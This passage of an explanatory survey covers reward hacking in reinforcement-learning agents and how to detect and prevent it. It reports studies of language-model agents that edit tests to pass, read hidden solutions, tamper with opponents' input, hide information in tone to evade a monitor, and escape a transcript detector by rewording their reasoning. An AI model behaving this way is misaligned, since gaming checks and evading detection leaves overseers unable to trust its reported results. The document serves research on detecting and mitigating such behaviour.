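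What an agent has just seen can matter as much as its training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see no earlier work by teammates, 33% cheated on a task with visible tests. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The example both showed agents how to cheat and suggested that cheating was acceptable, so this result doesn't separate the two effects.

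Vaid's test with a new problem comes closer to isolating disposition. Agents again had no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The agents may have learned some general tricks from the earlier example, but they could not have copied a solution to the new problem from it.

The ability to exploit a reward is harder to separate from the disposition to do so when an agent learns from that reward. If the agent stumbles on an exploit that earns more than its usual behaviour, training makes the exploit more likely, so finding it tends to create a habit of using it. The Qwen2.5 models did not have this habit in the boat race before RL, and acquired it during the same training in which they learned to earn points. A game agent trained from scratch has no instructions to reinterpret and no earlier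 training in honesty, so its designer has to rely mainly on the reward, the environment and limits on how far the policy can change.

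## How can the pursuit of an unintended objective be detected?

A designer can start checking for unintended objectives before training an agent, because a reward function can score any recorded game. If the function gives a bad game a higher return than a good one, training with it would reward the agent for playing badly.

### Ranking recorded games

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of what happened in one episode. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

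σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In their example, a car earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A driver who arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and the human ranking agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

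The same check could have exposed the incentive to die in the iron-sword curriculum. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that searches for 1,000 ticks and finds nothing loses about 63 points, while one that dies at once loses 50. A person would rank the search higher. But the check would have exposed this only if the designer had included a game in which the agent dies at once, and a designer who thought to include one would already have nearly found the fault.

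To get a more varied sample, Muslimani and colleagues partly trained agents on several different rewards and recorded their behaviour. In their small test world, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. Minecraft would presumably need more than 12, since there are far more ways to play it. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the games being compared start from the same distribution of states, so a designer can then add such shaping without repeating the check.

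Eleven people with RL experience tried the method on a 4 × 4 grid world, in which an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Given two reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% of the time when they had the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the grid world's own performance measure, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

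### Auditing the outcome during training

During training, the designer can keep a record of the outcome that isn't used to calculate the reward. For a Minecraft crafting table, the reward program checks the inventory, and a separate program can log every crafting event and every table the agent picks up. Each rewarded table should match an entry in that log. The invented figures below show how an audit of 100 games might look at two points in training.

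| First table in the game | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 40 | 95 |
| Crafted | 38 | 12 |
| Picked up | 2 | 3 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 80 |

The average reward for tables rises from 0.40 to 0.95, but this is weak evidence of progress because most of the tables at the later point have no known origin. VPT's phantom crafting tables would have produced a similar pattern. The audit has to count games instead of tables because only the first table in each game earns a reward. Otherwise, three real tables in one game could hide phantom ones in two others.

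Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a similar gap for language models at each training step t:

G(t) = (1/N) Σ (proxy rewardᵢ − clean rewardᵢ)

The sum covers the N outputs sampled at that step. In the Minecraft example, the later gap is (95 − 15)/100 = 0.80.

The gap between the two records is more informative than their correlation. If every game contains exactly one phantom item, the proxy is too high by the same amount each time, and the correlation is still perfect. Pan and colleagues found that proxy and true reward can remain strongly correlated even when an agent is hacking the proxy.

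An audit can be stricter than a reward because it doesn't withhold points from an agent that finds a useful item in a chest. It can count the ingots that came from chests and let the designer decide whether that matters. This advantage weakens if the designer adds the audit to the reward or keeps only the runs that pass it, because both favour agents that get past the audit.

The independent record can also be wrong in the same way as the reward. In StarCraft II, the number of battles won was a sensible record until the built-in AI started winning them. In programming, tests hidden from the agent serve a similar purpose. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these tests with a language model that judged the agents' work, and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

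### Watching the agent and changing its world

After training, the designer can watch the agent play, which is how researchers found the hallucinated Oracle and several other exploits. Rare exploits take a long time to find this way. If an agent uses an exploit in 2% of its games, someone who watches 50 random games has a 64% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to watch about 150 games, or 25 hours of ten-minute episodes at normal speed. Starting with the highest-scoring games helps if the exploit earns a lot, but a phantom table earns one point, the same as a real one. To spot the phantom table, a viewer would also have to notice that no planks had disappeared.

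Muslimani and colleagues point out that a designer who repeatedly trains an agent, watches it and adjusts the reward may end up with a reward that works only for one learning algorithm or one version of the environment.

A designer can't tell apart goals that produce the same behaviour just by watching the agent. The designer has to change the world, as researchers did when they replaced a tree trunk with a villager and when they moved the coin in CoinRun. To test an agent meant to make an iron sword, the designer could start it beside a crafting table with two ingots and a stick in its inventory. An agent that pursues the sword should craft it straight away. One that leaves to chop trees is probably following the rewards for earlier items or a memorised order of steps.

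Before running the test, the designer should write down what behaviour to expect under each possible goal, because almost any behaviour can seem to fit some goal afterwards. The unfamiliar start could also confuse an agent that has the right goal, so it would help to check that the same agent crafts the sword when it has gathered the materials itself, and to try several starts that differ in only one respect.

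### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

RL agents play far more games than people can watch, so researchers have built automatic detectors. Two common measures of a detector are precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it catches. Another is the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for random guessing.

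Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable. While the unknown policy plays, the detector calculates at regular intervals how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. It then summarises these differences over the whole episode, for example by their average or range.

They tested three versions of the detector on 74 policies for their traffic and COVID simulations, of which 38 were problematic. The AUROC ranged from 45% to 89%, and every version fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. On the COVID task, the version that used the range of the differences reached 88%, while one that used their average did slightly worse than guessing. A designer would not know in advance which version to use.

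They also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at whichever alarm threshold gave the best result. This makes the detectors look better than they are. In one traffic task, seven of the ten policies were problematic, and all three versions scored 0.824. A detector that raised an alarm for every policy would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1 score:

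2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.824

These detectors measure how unusual a policy is, which may have little to do with whether it is harmful. In Minecraft, the natural choice of trusted policy would be one that imitates people. An agent that had become much better than people at finding diamonds would then look unusual, while one that attacked villagers for a few seconds per game might not.

### Six detectors for game agents

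In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 15 environments, including five Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3% of them to be reward hacking. On these episodes, the combined system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. It detected hacking 9 to 15 episodes after it began, depending on the experiment. These results come from the 2025 version of the study, which Shihab and colleagues revised in January 2026 as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

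In 1,000 such episodes, the system would catch 174 of 213 hacks and raise 48 false alarms. Its alarms would be much less reliable if hacking were rarer. With the same error rates and only 20 hacks in 1,000 episodes, it would catch about 16 and raise about 60 false alarms, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

The system also needs the true reward, which a designer may not have. Two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, using either their ratio or their correlation over 50 steps. Removing either of these detectors reduced the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, more than removing any other detector. Shihab and colleagues removed detectors one at a time, so their results don't show how well the system works without any true reward. A designer who has a reliable true reward at every step can already carry out an outcome audit.

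The other detectors look for odd reward patterns, unfamiliar sequences of three actions, extreme scores and interference with the reward code. The bug-exploit detector relies on extreme scores, so it would probably miss a phantom table. The detector's reported precision of 75% and recall of 80% also rest on few cases, since the study's percentages imply that bug exploits and the two kinds of interference with the reward together made up only about 47 of the labelled episodes.

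### Reading transcripts cheaply

Language models can judge an agent's transcript, but running a large model on every episode is expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller network on 5,689 transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. The network converts the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output into 128 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to estimate whether the agent hacked the task.

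Belenky and colleagues tested their detector on 690 transcripts from tasks not in its training data. It caught 83% of hacks when set to raise false alarms on 5% of the transcripts without hacks, and its AUROC was 95%. On an easier set of 442 transcripts, which excluded agents that had refused to hack, it caught 91% of hacks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. The researchers estimate that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the GPT-5.4 judge.

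The detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues trained a new version on commands and outputs alone, it caught only 23% of hacks. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents do too. The lower figure may be more relevant to Minecraft agents that play by mouse and keyboard, because they write no reasoning.

Rewording an agent's written reasoning can hide a hack from a detector. Belenky and colleagues took 30 detected hacks and had a language model rewrite the reasoning in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged. Seven of them then escaped detection. All the hacks in their data came from agents instructed to hack, and an agent that discovers an exploit by accident during ordinary training might leave different traces.

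### Finding the step where hacking began

A designer who knows when hacking began can return to a version of the agent saved before that point. Wang and colleagues tested whether a detector could find this point from training logs. They trained a small language model to follow instructions and answer health questions, and used another model to judge its answers. They planted a fault by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise.

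Because they controlled the bonus, they could calculate the gap G(t) exactly. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both exceeded set thresholds. Since the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. Hacking developed in six of the eight training runs.

Their detector is a language-model agent that is given the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring rules, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which the hacking began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, in runs where hacking began between steps 68 and 478. Most of that error came from one run, where its estimate was 82 steps late. The onset in that run was uncertain, since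 the different thresholds had placed it between steps 301 and 443. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases.

All six test runs contained hacking, so a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from these results. Planted features such as praise are also fairly easy to count in text. In Minecraft, the detector would need a log of events such as items crafted, damage dealt and places visited, and it could find only shortcuts that appear in the log.

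### Planting exploits to count them

Recall for natural exploits is hard to measure because nobody knows how many there are. The three experts who labelled episodes for Shihab and colleagues agreed closely, but they could all have overlooked the same exploit. If they had missed as many hacks as they found, and the detectors had missed those too, the true recall would be 41% instead of 82%. The labels for the study's other 13,091 episodes are even less reliable, because an episode counted as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels.

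Artificial examples have known labels but may contain errors. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which uses generated examples of hacking in code, recommends that people inspect such examples thoroughly.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant exploits in games and automatically record when an agent uses one, which avoids the need for a judge. In 21 text games, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, they gave the agent access to a simulated file system where some files contain an exploit. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, one file holds the solution, and another reveals a bug that lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one.

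The table shows how often 12 language models used each kind of exploit at least once in a series of three games.

| Planted exploit | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Use a bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Insert text into the opponent's input | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

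The overall average was 17.2%. A model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but used a bug in 28% of series, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series and tampered with them in only 5.7%. A designer who tested only one kind of exploit could easily misjudge a model.

In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Telling the models that they would be punished or replaced if they lost made little difference.

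The counts are exact, but they don't establish intent. The system records a hack whenever an agent opens the solution file, even if it does so out of curiosity, and the standard instructions didn't say whether the agent could read other files. Roth and colleagues argue that many hacks were deliberate, because some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and a model that hacked once in a series of Wordle games almost always did so again. The reasoning is stronger evidence than the repetition, because an agent might repeat a trick that worked without having understood that it was forbidden.

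Planted exploits may also be easier to find than natural ones. An agent that can list files will soon come across a solution stored one folder down, whereas VPT's agent had to click on a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment. Roth and colleagues add that their method assumes a game has no bugs of its own and is poorly suited to complex environments that already have some. In Minecraft, an agent that used none of the planted exploits could still be using a natural one.

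Even so, planted exploits could provide a much-needed test of detectors in open-world games. Shihab and colleagues tested theirs on Atari games, but the more recent detectors of Belenky and Wang and their colleagues work on text and commands. One team could put known glitches, including the phantom table, into some copies of Minecraft and log every use, then give a second team only the recordings and rewards. Comparing the second team's detections with the log would measure their detectors' recall for those glitches, and the unmodified copies would help show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

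## What keeps an agent on the intended task?

Repairing a game or its reward fixes only the exploits that someone has noticed. More general methods change part of the training: the reward, how far the policy may move from a trusted one, how far ahead the agent plans, who judges its behaviour, or what data it learns from.

### Rewarding a step only in its place

An item list rewards a crafting table whenever the agent first gets one. A reward machine, like those that Castanver and colleagues used, can reward the table only if the agent has already collected wood. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a program called a labelling function to list the relevant events at each step of the game, such as "collected wood". The machine's current stage, called its state, and these events together determine its next state and the reward. A machine for a wooden pickaxe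 could look like this:

| Current state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wood | Agent collects enough wood | 1 | Has wood |
| Has wood | Agent places a crafting table | 1 | Table placed |
| Table placed | Agent crafts a wooden pickaxe | 1 | Finished |

All other events earn nothing and leave the machine in the same state. If the agent collects wood twice, places a table, breaks it, places it again and crafts a pickaxe, it receives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The machine never returns to an earlier state, so the agent can't earn more than 3 points by repeating a step. The agent also has to see the machine's state, because the right action in the same forest depends on whether the agent already has enough wood.

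A machine can also include forbidden events. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, an agent has to bring coffee to an office, and the episode ends without reward if it steps on a decoration. This deters the agent because its only reward comes at the end. In the pickaxe machine, an agent that hit a villager after placing the table would already have 2 points and would lose only the chance of a third, so the designer would also have to subtract points.

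Toro Icarte and colleagues tested reward machines in a Minecraft-like grid world with ten crafting tasks, such as making a bridge from wood and iron at a factory. The machine for the bridge let the agent collect the wood and iron in either order. They ran six trials on each of ten random maps. They describe standard Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action, as hopeless there, even though it had access to the machine's state. Agents learned far better when the algorithm also used the machine's rules. After each action, one version calculated the reward it would have received in every other state of the machine and learned from all of these cases. An agent that reached the factory before it had the materials could therefore still learn the way there.

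These experiments measured how quickly agents learned and how well they did the task. They don't show that a machine keeps an agent on its task better than an item list does, because all the agents had the same machine.

Another of their methods trained a separate policy for each move between machine states, much like training in phases. It learned quickly but often produced a worse overall policy. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to run back and forth between two points. With separate policies, it ran at full speed to each point, overshot, and completed about six laps. An agent that learned the whole task slowed down before each turn and completed about nine. This supports the worry that, in the iron-sword curriculum, the best way to finish one phase can be a bad start to the next.

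A reward machine also depends on its labelling function. If the event for the second step were "a table enters the inventory", VPT's phantom table would move the machine on to a state where the agent couldn't craft anything. Using "agent places a table" as the event is safer.

Quantities cause a different problem. A reward machine has no counters, so it needs a separate state for every count it has to remember. An iron sword needs only one extra state for its second ingot. But a machine would need 616,896 states to track every combination of the wood and stone items that Baker and colleagues rewarded, with up to 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks and 11 cobblestones.

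### A shaped reward that went with strong play

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used a much looser reward to train OpenAI Five. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. Winning earned 5 points for every hero on the team, and destroying a barracks earned 6. A hero also earned 6 points for every 1,000 gold it gained and lost 1 for dying.

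The designers chose these values at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed them little. They allowed for overlap between rewards. Killing an enemy hero brings gold and experience, which already earn a lot of reward, so the kill itself subtracts 0.6 points. But the gold reward is one-sided, like the bicycle's bonus, because a hero loses no reward when it spends or loses gold. Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that the guarantees of that method don't apply.

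Two further rules made the reward harder to exploit. One made it zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI Five trained mostly against copies of itself, so without this rule both teams could have earned more by avoiding each other and collecting gold for as long as possible. With the rule, a team earns reward only by doing better than its opponent. If every hero on both teams collects 1,000 gold, for example, each gains 6 points and loses 6.

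A team that was ahead could still have gone on collecting gold instead of finishing the game. The other rule makes this less attractive by reducing every reward except the one for winning as the game goes on:

reward at T minutes = original reward × 0.6^(T/10)

After 45 minutes, rewards other than winning are worth about a tenth of their original value, so winning is worth as much as 8,300 gold, compared with as much as 830 at the start. Berner and colleagues introduced the rule for a different reason, which was to stop the agent from neglecting the early game, when heroes are much weaker and produce less reward. The faster income late in the game therefore cancels some of the extra weight on winning.

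OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. The agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and scripts bought its items. Its success shows that an agent can play the intended task very well even when its reward doesn't guarantee that it will. Competent opponents may also have helped keep it on task, because a team that collects gold while its base is under attack loses to them.

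In a smaller test, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning or losing. It learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but needed far more training than the agent with the shaped reward. Its planning horizon was also an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

A designer can't directly apply the zero-sum rule to a Minecraft agent that plays alone. Declining weights would be easy to copy, but they could discourage the agent from collecting materials late in a long episode, when it may still need them.

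### Limiting how far the policy can change

VPT's KL penalty preserved skills that the agent had learned from people. The same kind of penalty can also discourage reward hacking, because an agent that acts much like a person is less likely to do the odd things that many exploits require. The agent then maximises

J(π) − λ(1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ), π₀(·|sₜ))]

J(π) is the proxy return of policy π, scaled by 1 − γ, and π₀ is the trusted policy. π(·|sₜ) gives the probabilities of all actions in the state at step t, E is the average over episodes, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

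In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that limiting changes in an agent's action probabilities can miss important changes in its behavior, because small changes in its actions can lead it to very different states. Suppose a trusted policy has a 0.01% chance of stepping into lava at each step, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.036 per step, but over 300 steps the chance of dying rises from 3% to 95%. Suppose instead that the trusted policy passes trees on the left or right equally often, and the new one goes left 99% of the time. This change is harmless, but the KL divergence at each tree is about 0.64, roughly 18 times the per-step figure for lava.

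Laidlaw and colleagues propose to limit the change in the states that the agent visits. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) the same share for the trusted policy. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²

χ² = Σ μ(s, a) · [μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1]

with the sum over all states and actions. The penalty grows quickly when the agent often visits situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches.

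They set λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward, both measured under the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the agent therefore stays closer to the trusted policy when the correlation is weak.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a minimum for the gain in true reward over the trusted policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward,

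true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

When r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1, and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, this minimum falls to −0.25, so the true reward could have fallen.

They compared the two penalties in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin simulations and in a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

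| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

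Both penalties prevented the collapse in the top row. The KL penalty barely improved on the trusted policy for COVID and did slightly worse than it for insulin, while the χ² penalty improved on it in every task. In the insulin task, a policy's actions could stay close to the trusted policy's, with slightly less insulin each time, and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

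The size of the advantage is less certain. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty strength, judged by true reward, which a designer normally can't measure. In the traffic task, one version of their method, a χ² penalty on states alone, scored −2.2, well below the KL penalty.

It is also harder to use because nobody can calculate χ² exactly in a large game. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

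In Minecraft, limiting which states an agent visits could make the goal itself harder to reach. If a human-like policy spends one step in 100,000 mining diamonds and a better agent spends one in 100, this improvement alone adds about 10 to χ². Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to KL penalties in *MONA*. They argue that the distance between two policies has no direct connection to how dangerous the new one is, and that the right penalty strength is hard to judge when nobody can detect the hacking.

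### Planning one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues' own method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes how far ahead the agent plans. An ordinary RL agent will prepare an exploit now if the exploit earns enough later. With MONA, training gives an action no credit for rewards that arrive after the current step. The agent instead chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

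Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. For example, an experienced Minecraft player could approve of picking up the crafting table before going underground. The iron-sword phases also shortened the agent's horizon, but they included no similar approval to make it prepare for later phases.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. The second point offsets 100 steps of penalties, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the exploit increases the agent's total reward even though it takes longer.

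Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents that planned a single step did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates for agents with neural networks, using the original project's released data. Ordinary RL produced the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in this test from a policy that already did the task properly, so it was unusually good. When they added noise to it, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, which brought them closer to the horizons at which they learn the exploit. But even with a lot of noise, agents did well at some horizons without hacking.

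Heath replaced the ideal approval with a network that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best run had no hacking either, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training, which is plausible, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original runs lasted about a million. An agent that can barely do the task also has little opportunity to show whether it would cheat.

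MONA can reduce performance even with enough training. If the overseer can't see why an unusual plan is good, training gives the agent no incentive to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go, which experts at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo would probably not have learned that move under MONA. They proved that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval is the expert's true expected return after each action. Ordinary RL will still usually earn more observed reward. They considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and advised against using MONA on them.

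The method also fails if the approval depends on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its summary. With ordinary RL, it learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary.

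MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. VPT's phantom table might come close to being one, although it takes two actions. Clicking on the table's recipe looks like ordinary crafting, so an overseer would probably approve it. The agent then closes the inventory too early and immediately earns the point. The designer could treat the whole inventory visit as one step, but someone would still have to notice that no planks had disappeared.

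### Asking people instead of writing a reward

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write as code. BASALT, a Minecraft competition that began in 2021, therefore gave entrants no reward function. Its four tasks were finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a village house. Entrants received short written instructions and recordings of people doing the tasks. Human judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that had done better.

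The house-building task asked for a house in the style of the village, built without harming the village. A program could count the blocks in a wall but would struggle to tell whether the house matched its neighbours. A judge can also mark down an agent that destroys another house in the process, even if nobody thought to write a penalty for it. The judges' choices decide the ranking but don't by themselves train the agent. In the 2022 competition, human players still ranked well above the best agents.

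Researchers can train an agent on human judgement by having people compare short clips of its behaviour and fitting a reward network to their choices. Klissarov and colleagues did the same with a language model's choices between NetHack messages. An agent trained on human choices learns to produce clips that people prefer. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between it and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

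The evaluators knew what a grasp was, but they couldn't judge the distance between the hand and the object from a single camera angle. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, though a second camera might also have worked.

### Penalising hacks and removing examples of them

If a designer can detect an exploit, they can penalise the agent for using it or remove examples of it from the training data. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, compared these approaches on a small programming task for language models. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test that checks it, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A model can therefore cheat by editing the test to accept any answer.

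The researchers first trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but fewer than 200 of them (about 1.2%) passed by cheating. After imitating these solutions and then training with RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of test problems, although it had not learned to cheat from RL alone. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples and almost never cheated, so the effect also depends on the model.

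Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on the Qwen model. One reduced the reward for a successful hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively, but even the largest left a reward of 0.25 for a hack, more than for an honest failure. Honest work earns more on average only if the model's chance of solving the problem is above 1 − p, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest.

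All the remedies brought hacking below 20%, but they affected honest work differently:

- With penalties, the model's rate of correct answers recovered and kept rising during training.
- A strict instruction not to touch the test reduced correct answers to zero, and a milder one left them at about 40%.
- Removing the cheating examples before imitation kept hacking near zero, and correct answers reached about 78%, the highest rate of all.

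Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of these problems, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 38% to 15%.

Clean data can't prevent an agent from discovering an exploit. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to cheat through RL without imitating any examples, and cheated on about 60% of problems. In one case it couldn't reach the target of 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. VPT's agent probably found phantom tables similarly, by trying unusual actions during RL. Removing clips of players attacking villagers from its training videos might still have made the agent less likely to attack them.

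Hacking is also unusually easy to detect in this test, because a model can cheat only by editing something it should have left alone, and a program can find such edits by comparing the files. Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalties from a weaker detector may teach an agent to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour. Their loan experiment is less direct evidence for this than it appears, because in one run they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL.

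### What the designer has to know

Each method makes the reward somewhat easier to write but requires the designer to know something else. The table shows the knowledge each one would require for the iron sword.

| Method | What the designer has to know | Is this realistic for an iron sword? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | The steps, their order, and events that prove each step | Yes for crafting, less so for finding iron |
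| Zero-sum reward with declining weights | Roughly what each milestone is worth, and how an opponent is doing | Only the milestones, if the agent plays alone |
| KL penalty on actions | A trusted policy and a suitable penalty strength | Yes, using a policy that imitates people |
| Limit on visited states | A trusted policy that sometimes reaches the important states, and how well the proxy tracks the true reward | Partly, since imitation alone rarely gets far |
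| MONA | Which actions will be useful later, before seeing the result | Yes for large steps, but not for every mouse movement |
| Human judgement | What success looks like in the available video | Yes, apart from faults that the screen doesn't show |
| Penalty for hacks | How to detect the exploit throughout training | Only for exploits that somebody has anticipated |
| Data filtering | How to recognise the exploit in recorded examples | Yes for visible behaviour, such as attacking villagers |

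Penalties and data filtering require the designer to recognise the exploit. MONA and the limits on the policy can work against unforeseen exploits, but they may also prevent the agent from learning a good strategy that nobody has thought of.
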